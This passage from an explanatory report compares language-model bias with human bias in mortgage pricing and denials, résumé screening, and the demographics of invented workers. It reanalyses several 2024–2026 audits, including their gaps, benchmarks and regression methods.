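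Both comparisons could be called unfair. Loan officers often know an applicant's race, so the lenders' 2-point gap arose with more information about race than a name provides. The race label was one of only twelve lines in the prompt, which probably made it more prominent than it would be in a full loan file. The two studies also cover different years and types of loan. The evidence suggests that GPT-4 Turbo reacted more strongly than lenders to an explicit label, but it does not suggest that using the model on ordinary files would have widened a lender's gap.

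### A thousand loans with known credit scores

Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with lenders on the same loans. They matched mortgages from 2022 to records from Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from lenders. These records include the borrower's real credit score and later payments. The researchers picked 1,000 matched loans at random and asked the model to suggest an interest rate for each, without mentioning race. Since lenders had approved all of these loans, the researchers could compare interest rates but not approval decisions.

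The paper measures each lender's price as a rate spread, which is the loan's cost minus the going rate for similar loans that day. When a lender's spread was 1 percentage point higher, the model's suggested rate was 0.55 points higher on average. The paper calls this relationship strong, but 0.55 is a slope, and the t-statistic of 14.5 implies a correlation of only about 0.4, so the model and the lenders often disagreed about individual loans.

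About 9.7% of the borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind on payments by autumn 2024. The model's suggested rates predicted this better than the lenders' spreads did, but they added little predictive power beyond credit scores. The model seems to have assessed risk reasonably well mainly because its input included the credit score.

The next table gives the gaps between Black borrowers and others in this sample. The adjusted gaps account for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

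| Outcome | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Interval for adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' rate spread | 15 basis points | 3 basis points | −10 to 17 |
| Model's rate, race hidden | 30 basis points | 6 basis points | −4 to 15 |
| Model's rate, race stated | 68 basis points | 43 basis points | 27 to 58 |
| Borrowers who fell behind | 1.1 percentage points | −2.5 percentage points | −11 to 6 |

Telling the model a borrower's race added about 37 basis points to the adjusted gap, almost the same as in the first experiment. This result is fairly reliable because it comes from asking the model about the same loans twice, with and without the borrower's race.

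With race hidden, the model's estimated raw gap was 30 basis points, twice the lenders' 15, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be smaller. The model's gap was probably larger because its rates depended more on credit scores. A one-standard-deviation difference in credit score changed the model's rate by 46 basis points and the lenders' spread by only 18. If Black borrowers have lower scores on average, a model that charges more for low scores will widen the raw gap even when race is hidden.

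Bowen and colleagues conclude that Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, so the extra interest that the model recommended for Black borrowers was unlikely to maximize profits. The sample includes too few Black borrowers to support this conclusion. They do not report the number, but their averages can be used to estimate it. The model's mean rate was 3.920% for other borrowers and 3.937% for everyone, a difference of 0.017 points, while Black borrowers' rates were 0.303 points higher than other borrowers'. Dividing 0.017 by 0.303 gives a Black share of about 5.6%, or roughly 56 people, of whom only about six fell behind on payments.

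The sample is so small that the raw delinquency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher. The study's finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the groups were equally likely to miss payments.

In this sample, each additional percentage point in the model's interest rate was associated with a delinquency rate about 9 points higher. If the model's 43-basis-point penalty reflected real risk to the same extent, Black borrowers would have been roughly 4 percentage points more likely to fall behind than others with similar finances. The actual estimate was 2.5 points lower, but its interval extends to 6 points higher. The data therefore don't support the model's penalty, but they don't rule out a risk large enough to explain it. The lenders' small adjusted gap is also imprecise, for the same reason.

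### Applications that lenders had already denied

Bowen and colleagues could not compare a model's reasons with a lender's because their models gave none. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did so in *Hidden in the Reasons*, using applications that lenders had denied in 2023. For each denial, the lender had recorded at least one of nine standard reasons, such as credit history, collateral or too much debt.

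The researchers varied the neighbourhood and omitted the applicant's race. They took applications from census tracts, which are small statistical areas, with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a second version of each application, replacing the tract's minority population share and relative income with those of a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area, and kept everything about the applicant the same. The two tracts' incomes had to be within 10% of each other. This produced 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas.

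Four small open models judged both versions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. Llama-3.1-8B's gap averaged 12.0 points across all combinations of state and group, compared with 0.6 points for Mistral-7B.

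These figures can't show whether the models treated applicants more unequally than lenders did. The sample included only applications that lenders had denied, so the lenders' denial rate was 100% for every group, leaving no gap to compare with the models'. A fair test would also need applications that lenders approved.

Comparing the 20.6 points with a gap in the whole market would be equally wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite official figures for 2023, when lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans. Those figures cover both strong and weak applications. A sample of denied applications contains many more borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision. Bowen and colleagues also found larger gaps among riskier applications.

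The missing financial data may have widened the gaps further. Agarwal and colleagues' prompts contained no credit score, savings or employment history, because the public file doesn't include them. They point out that a model with so little information may rely more on the details it does have, including the neighbourhood. In Bowen's experiment, where the prompts did include credit scores, changing the city produced no clear approval gap. But Bowen's team also used a more capable model and gave only the city's name, while Agarwal's prompts stated the minority population as a percentage. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

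### Reasons that do not match the lenders'

When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version, which would leave an applicant with more problems to fix before trying again. This was true even of Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in denials. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-tract versions and 2.56 for the white-tract versions.

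Some of the reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the prompt. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the matched white tracts, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts, even though the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. Mistral-7B cited "other" in 51.3% of denials for Hispanic tracts in New York, compared with 7.7% for the white tracts. Such a vague reason is of little use to an applicant, and US rules require lenders to give specific ones.

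The researchers compared the models' reasons with the lenders' using Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If the lender's list contains only debt and the model's contains debt, collateral and credit history, they share one reason out of three, and the score is 0.33. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 across models, states and groups.

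These scores are low partly because the models gave so many reasons. In the example, the model found the lender's only reason and still scored 0.33. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest scores, typically gave four to six reasons per denial. The models also could not have known when a lender refused an applicant because of bad credit history. The scores show that the models did not reproduce lenders' stated reasoning, but they do not show how often the models missed the main problem.

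Changing the neighbourhood gives a clearer result. Three of the models gave reasons that matched the lender's slightly less well when the prompt described the real minority tract than when it described the substitute white one. The average difference was at most 0.023, but it suggests that the extra reasons came from the models, not from anything the lender had seen.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis of confidential records, which found that lenders gave "other" as a reason for denial more often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, and collateral less often. The models also gave "other" more often, but they gave collateral more often too. The comparison is loose because the Minneapolis Fed's analysis used applicants' own race, while the audit used the racial make-up of their neighbourhoods.

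### Asking a model not to be biased

Bowen and colleagues added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap between white and Black applicants disappeared, and its interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. Recommended rates fell by about 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants.

Instructing the model to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. It removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap, but it also lowered white applicants' approval rate by 4.2 percentage points and raised their interest rates by 18 basis points. Black applicants' interest rates rose too, by about 7 or 8 basis points. The rate gap narrowed only because white applicants' rates rose more, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the disadvantaged group is better off.

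Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on their small models: to make fair decisions that comply with the law, to ignore neighbourhood demographics, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates under each instruction, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
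| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in all four models, and some made it worse. The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. When told to comply with the law, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer reasons for minority tracts than for white ones. This apparent improvement came with a wider gap in Illinois, where the share of denials citing "other" rose from 61.1% to 68.1% for Black tracts and fell from 46.2% to 41.7% for white tracts.

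The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo is a more capable model, and its instruction to avoid bias was part of the question. Agarwal's team put theirs in the system message, a separate block of general instructions, and used a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on. They acknowledge that this could have weakened the effect. Bowen and colleagues tested their instructions only with explicit race labels, so it is unclear whether the instructions would have removed the smaller gap caused by names. A lender would need to test an instruction on its own model and prompts before relying on it.

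### Newer audits

Several audits from 2026 suggest that language models do not always disadvantage Black applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. All the applications included credit scores, and the two in each pair differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved applicants with white-sounding and Black-sounding names at similar rates and with about equal confidence in its decisions.

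The same general pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest neighbourhood gaps in Agarwal's study. A model can therefore pass one mortgage audit and do badly in another. The likely reasons are the different signals of race and the missing financial data, though nobody has tested the two separately.

Tripathy and Buckmann also calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity for Black-sounding and white-sounding names, then added a multiple of it while the model processed an application. In some layers this reversed nearly all the decisions, in one racial direction much more than the other. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40, so the added signal was much stronger than any name produces. The experiment shows that the models still contain information about race that can affect a decision, but not that it does so in normal use. The researchers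 could also create bias against Black applicants by rewording the prompt, without asking for biased results, which is a more practical worry.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences on decisions that models leave out of their stated reasoning. In its loan-approval task, it found unstated effects in favour of minority applicants in two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B. Across three tasks and six models, all 21 of the racial effects it detected favoured the minority group. The method filters out influences that a model openly discusses, so the count doesn't cover every possible racial bias.

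*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) suggests something similar. One of its three prompts is a request for a model to rate an application for a $10,000 personal loan, and it includes the applicant's race, sex, age, education and citizenship. As in Bowen's main experiment, the explicit labels make this more of a stress test than a simulation of normal lending.

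Bias can also enter before anyone makes a lending decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), Columbia University's DAPLab tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mortgage paperwork. In one test, the researchers added deposits from people or companies to a bank statement and asked the models which "could be of foreign origin". Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi flagged names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese in all 120 cases. Writing the same names in the Latin alphabet cut the rate to 52.9%, about the same as for Spanish and French names.

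The question invited the models to guess, and a name in another script is at least weak evidence of a foreign link. But a lender that used these flags to decide whose deposits need extra checks would place more demands on some applicants than others, and an audit of approval rates might not detect this difference.

None of these newer audits repeats Bowen's 6,000-prompt experiment, so they can't show how much the gap has changed since 2024. But they give good reason not to apply GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap to the models of late 2026, for which even the direction of the gap is uncertain. To test whether such a model would treat applicants more unequally than a particular lender, a researcher would need that lender's complete files, including credit scores and both approved and denied applications.

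## Do language models discriminate in hiring as human employers do?

Most recent models do not discriminate by race as human employers do. In field experiments, American employers respond less often to applicants with Black-sounding names than to equally qualified applicants with white-sounding names. A widely used model from 2023 showed the same gap, but most models that researchers have tested since treat the two groups about equally or slightly favour Black applicants. Models are more like employers in favouring younger applicants and, on average, applicants without disabilities. It is harder to establish how much models and employers differ, because researchers have often asked models for a kind of decision that employers in the field experiments never made.

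### Why résumé experiments suit this comparison

Economists used to estimate discrimination at work mainly from wage records. They attributed to discrimination any pay difference not explained by education, experience and similar factors. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, point out that this method gives an incomplete picture because wage records omit characteristics such as motivation and professional networks. The adjusted gaps in mortgage records have the same weakness.

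In résumé experiments, also called correspondence experiments, researchers assign names or other signals at random to fictitious applications. The two groups are equally qualified, so researchers don't need to adjust for differences between them.

Researchers usually report the result as a discrimination ratio. If 20% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants get a callback, the ratio is 0.75, meaning Black applicants are 25% less likely to get one. Many papers use the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when both groups get callbacks at the same rate. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are then equally far from zero, at −0.69 and +0.69.

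### What employers did

The best-known experiment is by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and published their results in 2004. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), applicants with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Few applicants of either kind heard back, so the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

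Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names. This proportional gap was smaller than in earlier work. The researchers suggest that very large employers may be less biased than others, and that the high contact rate may also help explain the difference.

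The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so on average men and women were equally likely to hear back. Applicants whose graduation dates implied an age over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower than that of younger applicants.

Lippens and colleagues combined 306 experiments from 169 studies, with over 900,000 applications. Their published paper reports discrimination ratios of 0.68 for Black applicants, 0.59 for applicants with disabilities and 1.04 for women. An earlier meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues covered 24 American experiments from 1989 to 2015. It found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and that this gap had not changed over time.

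These figures measure human bias only in hiring. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compared experiments from 2000 to 2024 and found that racial and ethnic gaps in positive responses were about 15% larger in hiring than in rental housing.

### Fourteen models as résumé screeners

Gao and colleagues copied Kline's design closely. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for one candidate at a time. They tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs each. The table shows results for ten of the models, and a positive gap means that white names were favoured.

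| Model | Candidates called back | Gap (percentage points) | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% |
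| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Its gap was practically the same as the employers' gap in Kline's study, where the main estimate is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues instead compare it with the 1.6 points they attribute to Kline's study after accounting for employer and occupation, and say the model's gap is larger.

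Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names and four had no detectable gap. The other two favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

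Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models and suggest that changes in training caused it, but the older generation consists of a single model. They also cite a 2023 study of a few models that found no detectable racial bias, although its résumés differed in more than the name. Release date explains little of the variation among the later models, since the two Llama models came out within months of each other, yet one favoured Black names by 3 points and the other had almost no gap. The safest reading is that one popular model in 2023 behaved like employers and none of the later ones in this audit did.

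### The same gap at different callback rates

GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of candidates, whereas Kline's employers contacted 24%. A gap of 2.1 points means something different at each rate:

| | White names | Black names | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, contacted | 25% | 23% | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, called back | 92% | 90% | 0.98 |

The model treated Black and white names more equally than employers did when measured by successful applications, but less equally when measured by rejections. It rejected applications with Black names about 27% more often than those with white names (roughly 10% against 8%), while employers failed to contact applicants with Black names only about 3% more often. An employer with only a few interview slots would also have to make the model much stricter, and nobody knows how large its racial gap would be then.

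These base rates can be unstable. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same job postings. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

That model also changed many individual decisions despite its small racial gap. It called back only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421. Since it called back so few people, a white-named candidate who got a callback had more than a 40% chance of losing it under the Black-sounding name. Black-named candidates lost callbacks under the white-sounding name about as often, so the group gap stayed close to zero. As with Priest's complaints, a model can treat groups about equally and still make unreliable decisions about individuals.

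The postings gave each model only a company, job title, location and date. With no job description to match against a candidate's history, small details may have had more influence than they would in real screening.

### Stated race, sex and disability

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested more models and many more jobs. They created résumés for 177 occupations that together cover nearly half of American employment. A block of text in each résumé stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability.

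A model saw two résumés for a job and had to choose one. The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as demographics, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. For two candidates who differ only in race, it reduces to:

log(chance of choosing the Black candidate ÷ chance of choosing the white candidate) = b

Wang and colleagues call b the log discrimination ratio and compare it with Lippens's figures for employers. The model values below are averages for 20 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models. All 20 are instruction-tuned, meaning that developers have trained them further to follow instructions and match human preferences.

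| Group | Models | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | +0.088 | −0.379 |
| Female compared with male | +0.123 | +0.040 |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | −0.060 | −0.530 |

All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Results for disability varied in direction, but the average was a small penalty.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model resembled employers who rely on group stereotypes when they know little about a person. When candidates had no work experience, which also hid their general skills from the model, the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The advantage for women shrank but did not disappear, and the change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance.

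### Which employers?

Lippens's worldwide average is only one possible human benchmark for race, and the choice of benchmark changes how biased the models look beside employers:

| Human benchmark | Coverage | Log discrimination ratio for race |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Newspaper advertisements in two US cities | −0.41 |
| Lippens and colleagues | Experiments in many countries | −0.38 |
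| Quillian and colleagues | 24 US experiments | −0.31 |
| Kline and colleagues | 108 large US companies | −0.09 |

The models' +0.088 has the opposite sign from all four employer benchmarks, but its relative size depends on the benchmark. The models look about a quarter as biased as employers by Lippens's or Quillian's figures, but just as biased by Kline's. A vendor selling to large American companies should probably use Kline's figure, since it describes the employers whose decisions the model would replace.

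The comparison for disability also depends on which human benchmark is used. Wang and colleagues cite an American experiment in which applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest, a log ratio of about −0.30. The models' penalty is a fifth of that figure and a ninth of Lippens's worldwide figure.

### Choosing one candidate is not the same as calling back

A deeper problem with comparing these numbers is that an employer in a correspondence experiment can call back both applicants or neither, while Wang's models had to pick exactly one.

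Suppose an employer has 100 vacancies, each with one white and one equally qualified Black applicant. It calls back both for 20 vacancies, neither for 78 and only the white applicant for 2. The white applicants get 22 callbacks and the Black applicants 20, a ratio of 0.91, close to Kline's result. Now suppose the employer must choose one applicant for every vacancy. If it breaks the 98 ties by tossing a coin, it will pick about 51 white and 49 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.96. If it always breaks ties in favour of the white applicant, it will pick no Black applicants. The callback figures are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them what the employer would do in a forced choice.

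The models' average of +0.088 means that, given two otherwise identical candidates, they would choose the Black candidate about 52.2% of the time. This figure may accurately describe how a model breaks ties, which matters when an employer has one place left, but it does not show that the model would give Black applicants 9% more callbacks.

The way race is indicated also matters. Employers in most race experiments saw a name, whereas Wang's models read a statement of race. In Bowen's mortgage audit, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank sharply when names replaced race labels. Gao's audit used names and yes-or-no decisions, and its results are closer to zero than Wang's average. On the log scale, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for Black names is about +0.07, and no other model exceeds +0.03. Wang's and Gao's audits differ in format, indication of race and choice of models, so it is not possible to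 say how much each difference contributed.

### Did training after the base model cause the reversal?

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions and concluded that the later training, which they call alignment, increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, the advantage for women by 396%, and the disability penalty by 152%.

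These percentages need context. The base models chose almost at random, and qualifications barely influenced them. The later training made models far more sensitive to nearly everything on a résumé, raising the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. One way to account for this is to divide each demographic effect by the effect of a year's work experience:

| Effect of being | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Base, as work experience | Tuned, as work experience |
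|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, the advantages for Black and female candidates grew only slightly, and the disability penalty fell. As Wang and colleagues say, the training made demographics more likely to decide a close contest, but most of that increase came with a general move away from random choices.

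They also looked for an explanation in Olmo-3, a model family with public training data. In the safety part of its later training data, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar content about gender and 40% less common than similar content about race. They then changed one demographic label at a time and measured how far this moved the model's internal activity towards choosing the labelled candidate. In the final layer of Olmo-3-32B, alignment shifted this measure by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates.

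This fits the idea that unequal training data caused the unequal treatment, but it is weak evidence for it. The final layer feeds directly into the model's answer, so its activity mostly reflects the choice the researchers want to explain. They also compared only three groups and did not retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the disability penalty changed.

The same model family gave a different result when names signalled race. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also had models choose between two candidates, using the names from Kline's experiment. The base version of Olmo 3 favoured Black-sounding names by 2 percentage points, and the preference disappeared after further training.

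### Does the reversal hold in other designs?

Bone and colleagues tested ten open models from 2025 or later on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date and kept the rival candidate the same. After full training, no model clearly favoured white-sounding names, and preferences for Black-sounding names ranged from zero to 5 points. Most models also favoured women, one of them by 10 points.

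On average, the later training moved the models 1.5 points towards Black-sounding names. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had favoured white-sounding names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, the average shift was close to zero. The result supports Wang's finding that recent models do not share employers' preference for white applicants, but it does not support the idea that training generally pushes models far in the opposite direction.

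On age, however, the models were biased in the same direction as employers. Every model was less likely to choose a candidate over 45 than one under 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Lippens and colleagues found that employers treat older applicants at least as badly as applicants from visible ethnic minorities. Part of the models' age effect may come from the study's design, because someone who graduated in 1991 and has the same job title as a recent graduate could look like a person whose career has stalled.

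The preference for women does not extend to pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 real-looking résumés, each in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. Each model estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

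The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name and pronouns. Men's résumés used words like "decisive", while women's used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised salary estimates in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised them for three of the four models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role.

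GPT-4o-mini's results differed between callbacks and salary estimates. In Gao's audit, its callback rate was 1.85 percentage points higher for women than for men. In Keita's audit, its salary estimates were about 1% higher for the male versions, though the follow-up found no clear effect of the name and pronouns on their own. Keita's result can't be compared with the callback experiments on human employers, because those employers never named a salary.

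Race differences in Keita's audit varied between models, and the white versions of the résumés ranked among the lowest on average, which is at least consistent with a reversal. But each group's résumés also listed different affiliations, and when the researchers tested whether models could recognize the groups, the models identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time.

Older research on a different kind of system found bias in the opposite direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) and Keita's paper both cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan of embedding models, which convert texts into numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. These models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and women's names in 11%. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which a GPT model gave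 women higher résumé scores but Black men lower ones. An employer therefore can't assume that a hiring tool favours Black applicants, or treats them equally, just because it uses a recent language model.

### When many employers use similar models

An average also doesn't show how bias varies across employers. In Kline's experiment, a woman who applied to a company that favoured men could apply to another that favoured women. If most companies used models with the same bias, applicants would be less able to avoid it by applying elsewhere. This is a realistic concern because a single supplier can serve much of the market. Gao and colleagues report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. They also report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

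Bone and colleagues tried to measure this risk by counting candidates as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of their ten models chose them less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for fully trained ones. It would be about 1% if the ten models made independent coin-flip decisions, and about 50% if they agreed perfectly, because every contest has a loser.

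Most of the increase came from models agreeing more, after further training, about which candidate suited the job. They agreed only slightly more in their demographic preferences. Those preferences still affected who was excluded, with an exclusion rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

The word "excluded" is stronger than the test supports. All ten models judged the same candidate against the same rival for the same vacancy, so a person could count as excluded after losing to one better applicant. Real job seekers apply for many jobs and face different competitors. Exclusion rates also depend heavily on the test's format. When Bone and colleagues had fully trained models rate candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, the rates rose to between 47% and 55%, although the later training had lowered older candidates' ratings by only 0.075 points relative to younger ones.

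## Do the people that models describe match population statistics?

The people that models describe usually don't match population statistics. When researchers ask a language model to describe many nurses or many engineers, it tends to give nearly all of them the same gender. In two audits from 2026, text models also overrepresented women relative to employment figures, except in heavily male jobs. Image models mostly overrepresent men. Nobody gains or loses a loan or an interview because of these descriptions, so it is also less clear what a model should produce.

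### Invented workers in 41 occupations

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers, including each worker's gender, ethnicity and salary. They made each request in a separate conversation, collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek), and compared them with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

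In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while the more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's workers and 89% of Gemini's.

A model can produce such lopsided results even if it has learned accurate workforce statistics. Suppose it has learned that 87% of nurses are women. If it picks the more likely gender every time, 100 separate requests for a nurse will produce 100 women. Each answer is reasonable, but together they overstate the share of women. This matters a lot to a company that generates hundreds of fictional customers to test a product, and much less to someone who wants one story.

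Picking the more likely gender doesn't explain all the differences, though. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models invented. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the BLS figures. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the model's majority gender was the minority in reality, and in 20 of those 27 the model made women the majority.

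The gaps for race were larger. On average across models and occupations, white workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Gemini described 99.9% of its housekeepers as Hispanic.

Part of the gap for white workers comes from labelling. The BLS counts Hispanic workers under a race as well, so its shares add up to more than 100%, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. If both sources used one label per person, the four gaps would roughly cancel out, but they add up to −11 points. A model that matched the workforce exactly but listed Hispanic people only as Hispanic could therefore appear to be missing up to about 11 points of white workers, which is about a third of the observed gap. Labelling can't explain the surplus of Hispanic and Asian workers.

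### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

An average gap can combine two different errors. A model might add women to every occupation, or it might make female jobs more female and male jobs more male. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two with a regression across occupations:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β(x − m)

Here p is the share of women among the workers the model describes in an occupation, x is the official share, and m is the official share in the median occupation, about 0.36. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1. In the median occupation, x − m is zero, so the prediction depends only on α. The shift is the distance between that prediction and 36%. The slope β measures exaggeration because it determines how quickly the model's share rises with the official share.

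For GPT-4, α is −0.13 and β is 14.91. The calculation for doctors, 46% of whom are women, goes like this:

1. Subtract the median from the official share: 0.46 − 0.36 = 0.10.
2. Multiply by β: 0.10 × 14.91 = 1.49.
3. Add α: 1.49 − 0.13 = 1.36.
4. Convert back to a share: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.36) = 0.80.

The regression predicts that 80% of GPT-4's doctors are women. For the median occupation it predicts 46.7%, an upward shift of 10.7 points from the official share. Between the median occupation and doctors, the official share rises by 10 points and the predicted share by 33, so GPT-4 exaggerates the difference between the two occupations. For an occupation with 20% women, the regression predicts only about 7%, because the exaggeration outweighs the upward shift.

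A slope (β) above 1 indicates amplification only when both sides of the equation are shares. The paper describes slopes above 1 as amplification on a different scale, where a model that matched the official figures exactly would have a β of about 5, assuming occupations were spread evenly from all-male to all-female. Gemini's β of 6.8 is not far above that. The other three models have slopes from 14.9 to 27.6, so they clearly exaggerate the gender differences between occupations.

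The shift for women is less reliable. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the general pattern. This method gives a shift of −7.6 points for Gemini, but the coefficients from an ordinary regression imply a shift of about +1.4. Three of the four models have a positive shift, yet the estimate for all four together is −6.1. The fitted curve can also be badly wrong about a single occupation. It predicts that about 12% of Gemini's software developers are women, but 85% of them were.

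The result for Black workers is much firmer. In the median occupation, about 11% of workers are Black, but the regression for all four models predicts that only 0.3% of the people they describe are. All four models have a shift of about −11 points, which is nearly the largest drop possible from 11%.

### When the extra women appear in training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the small 7B version of Olmo 3 at four stages of training: as a base model, after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state a gender, so they used another model to infer it from each of the 9,600 stories.

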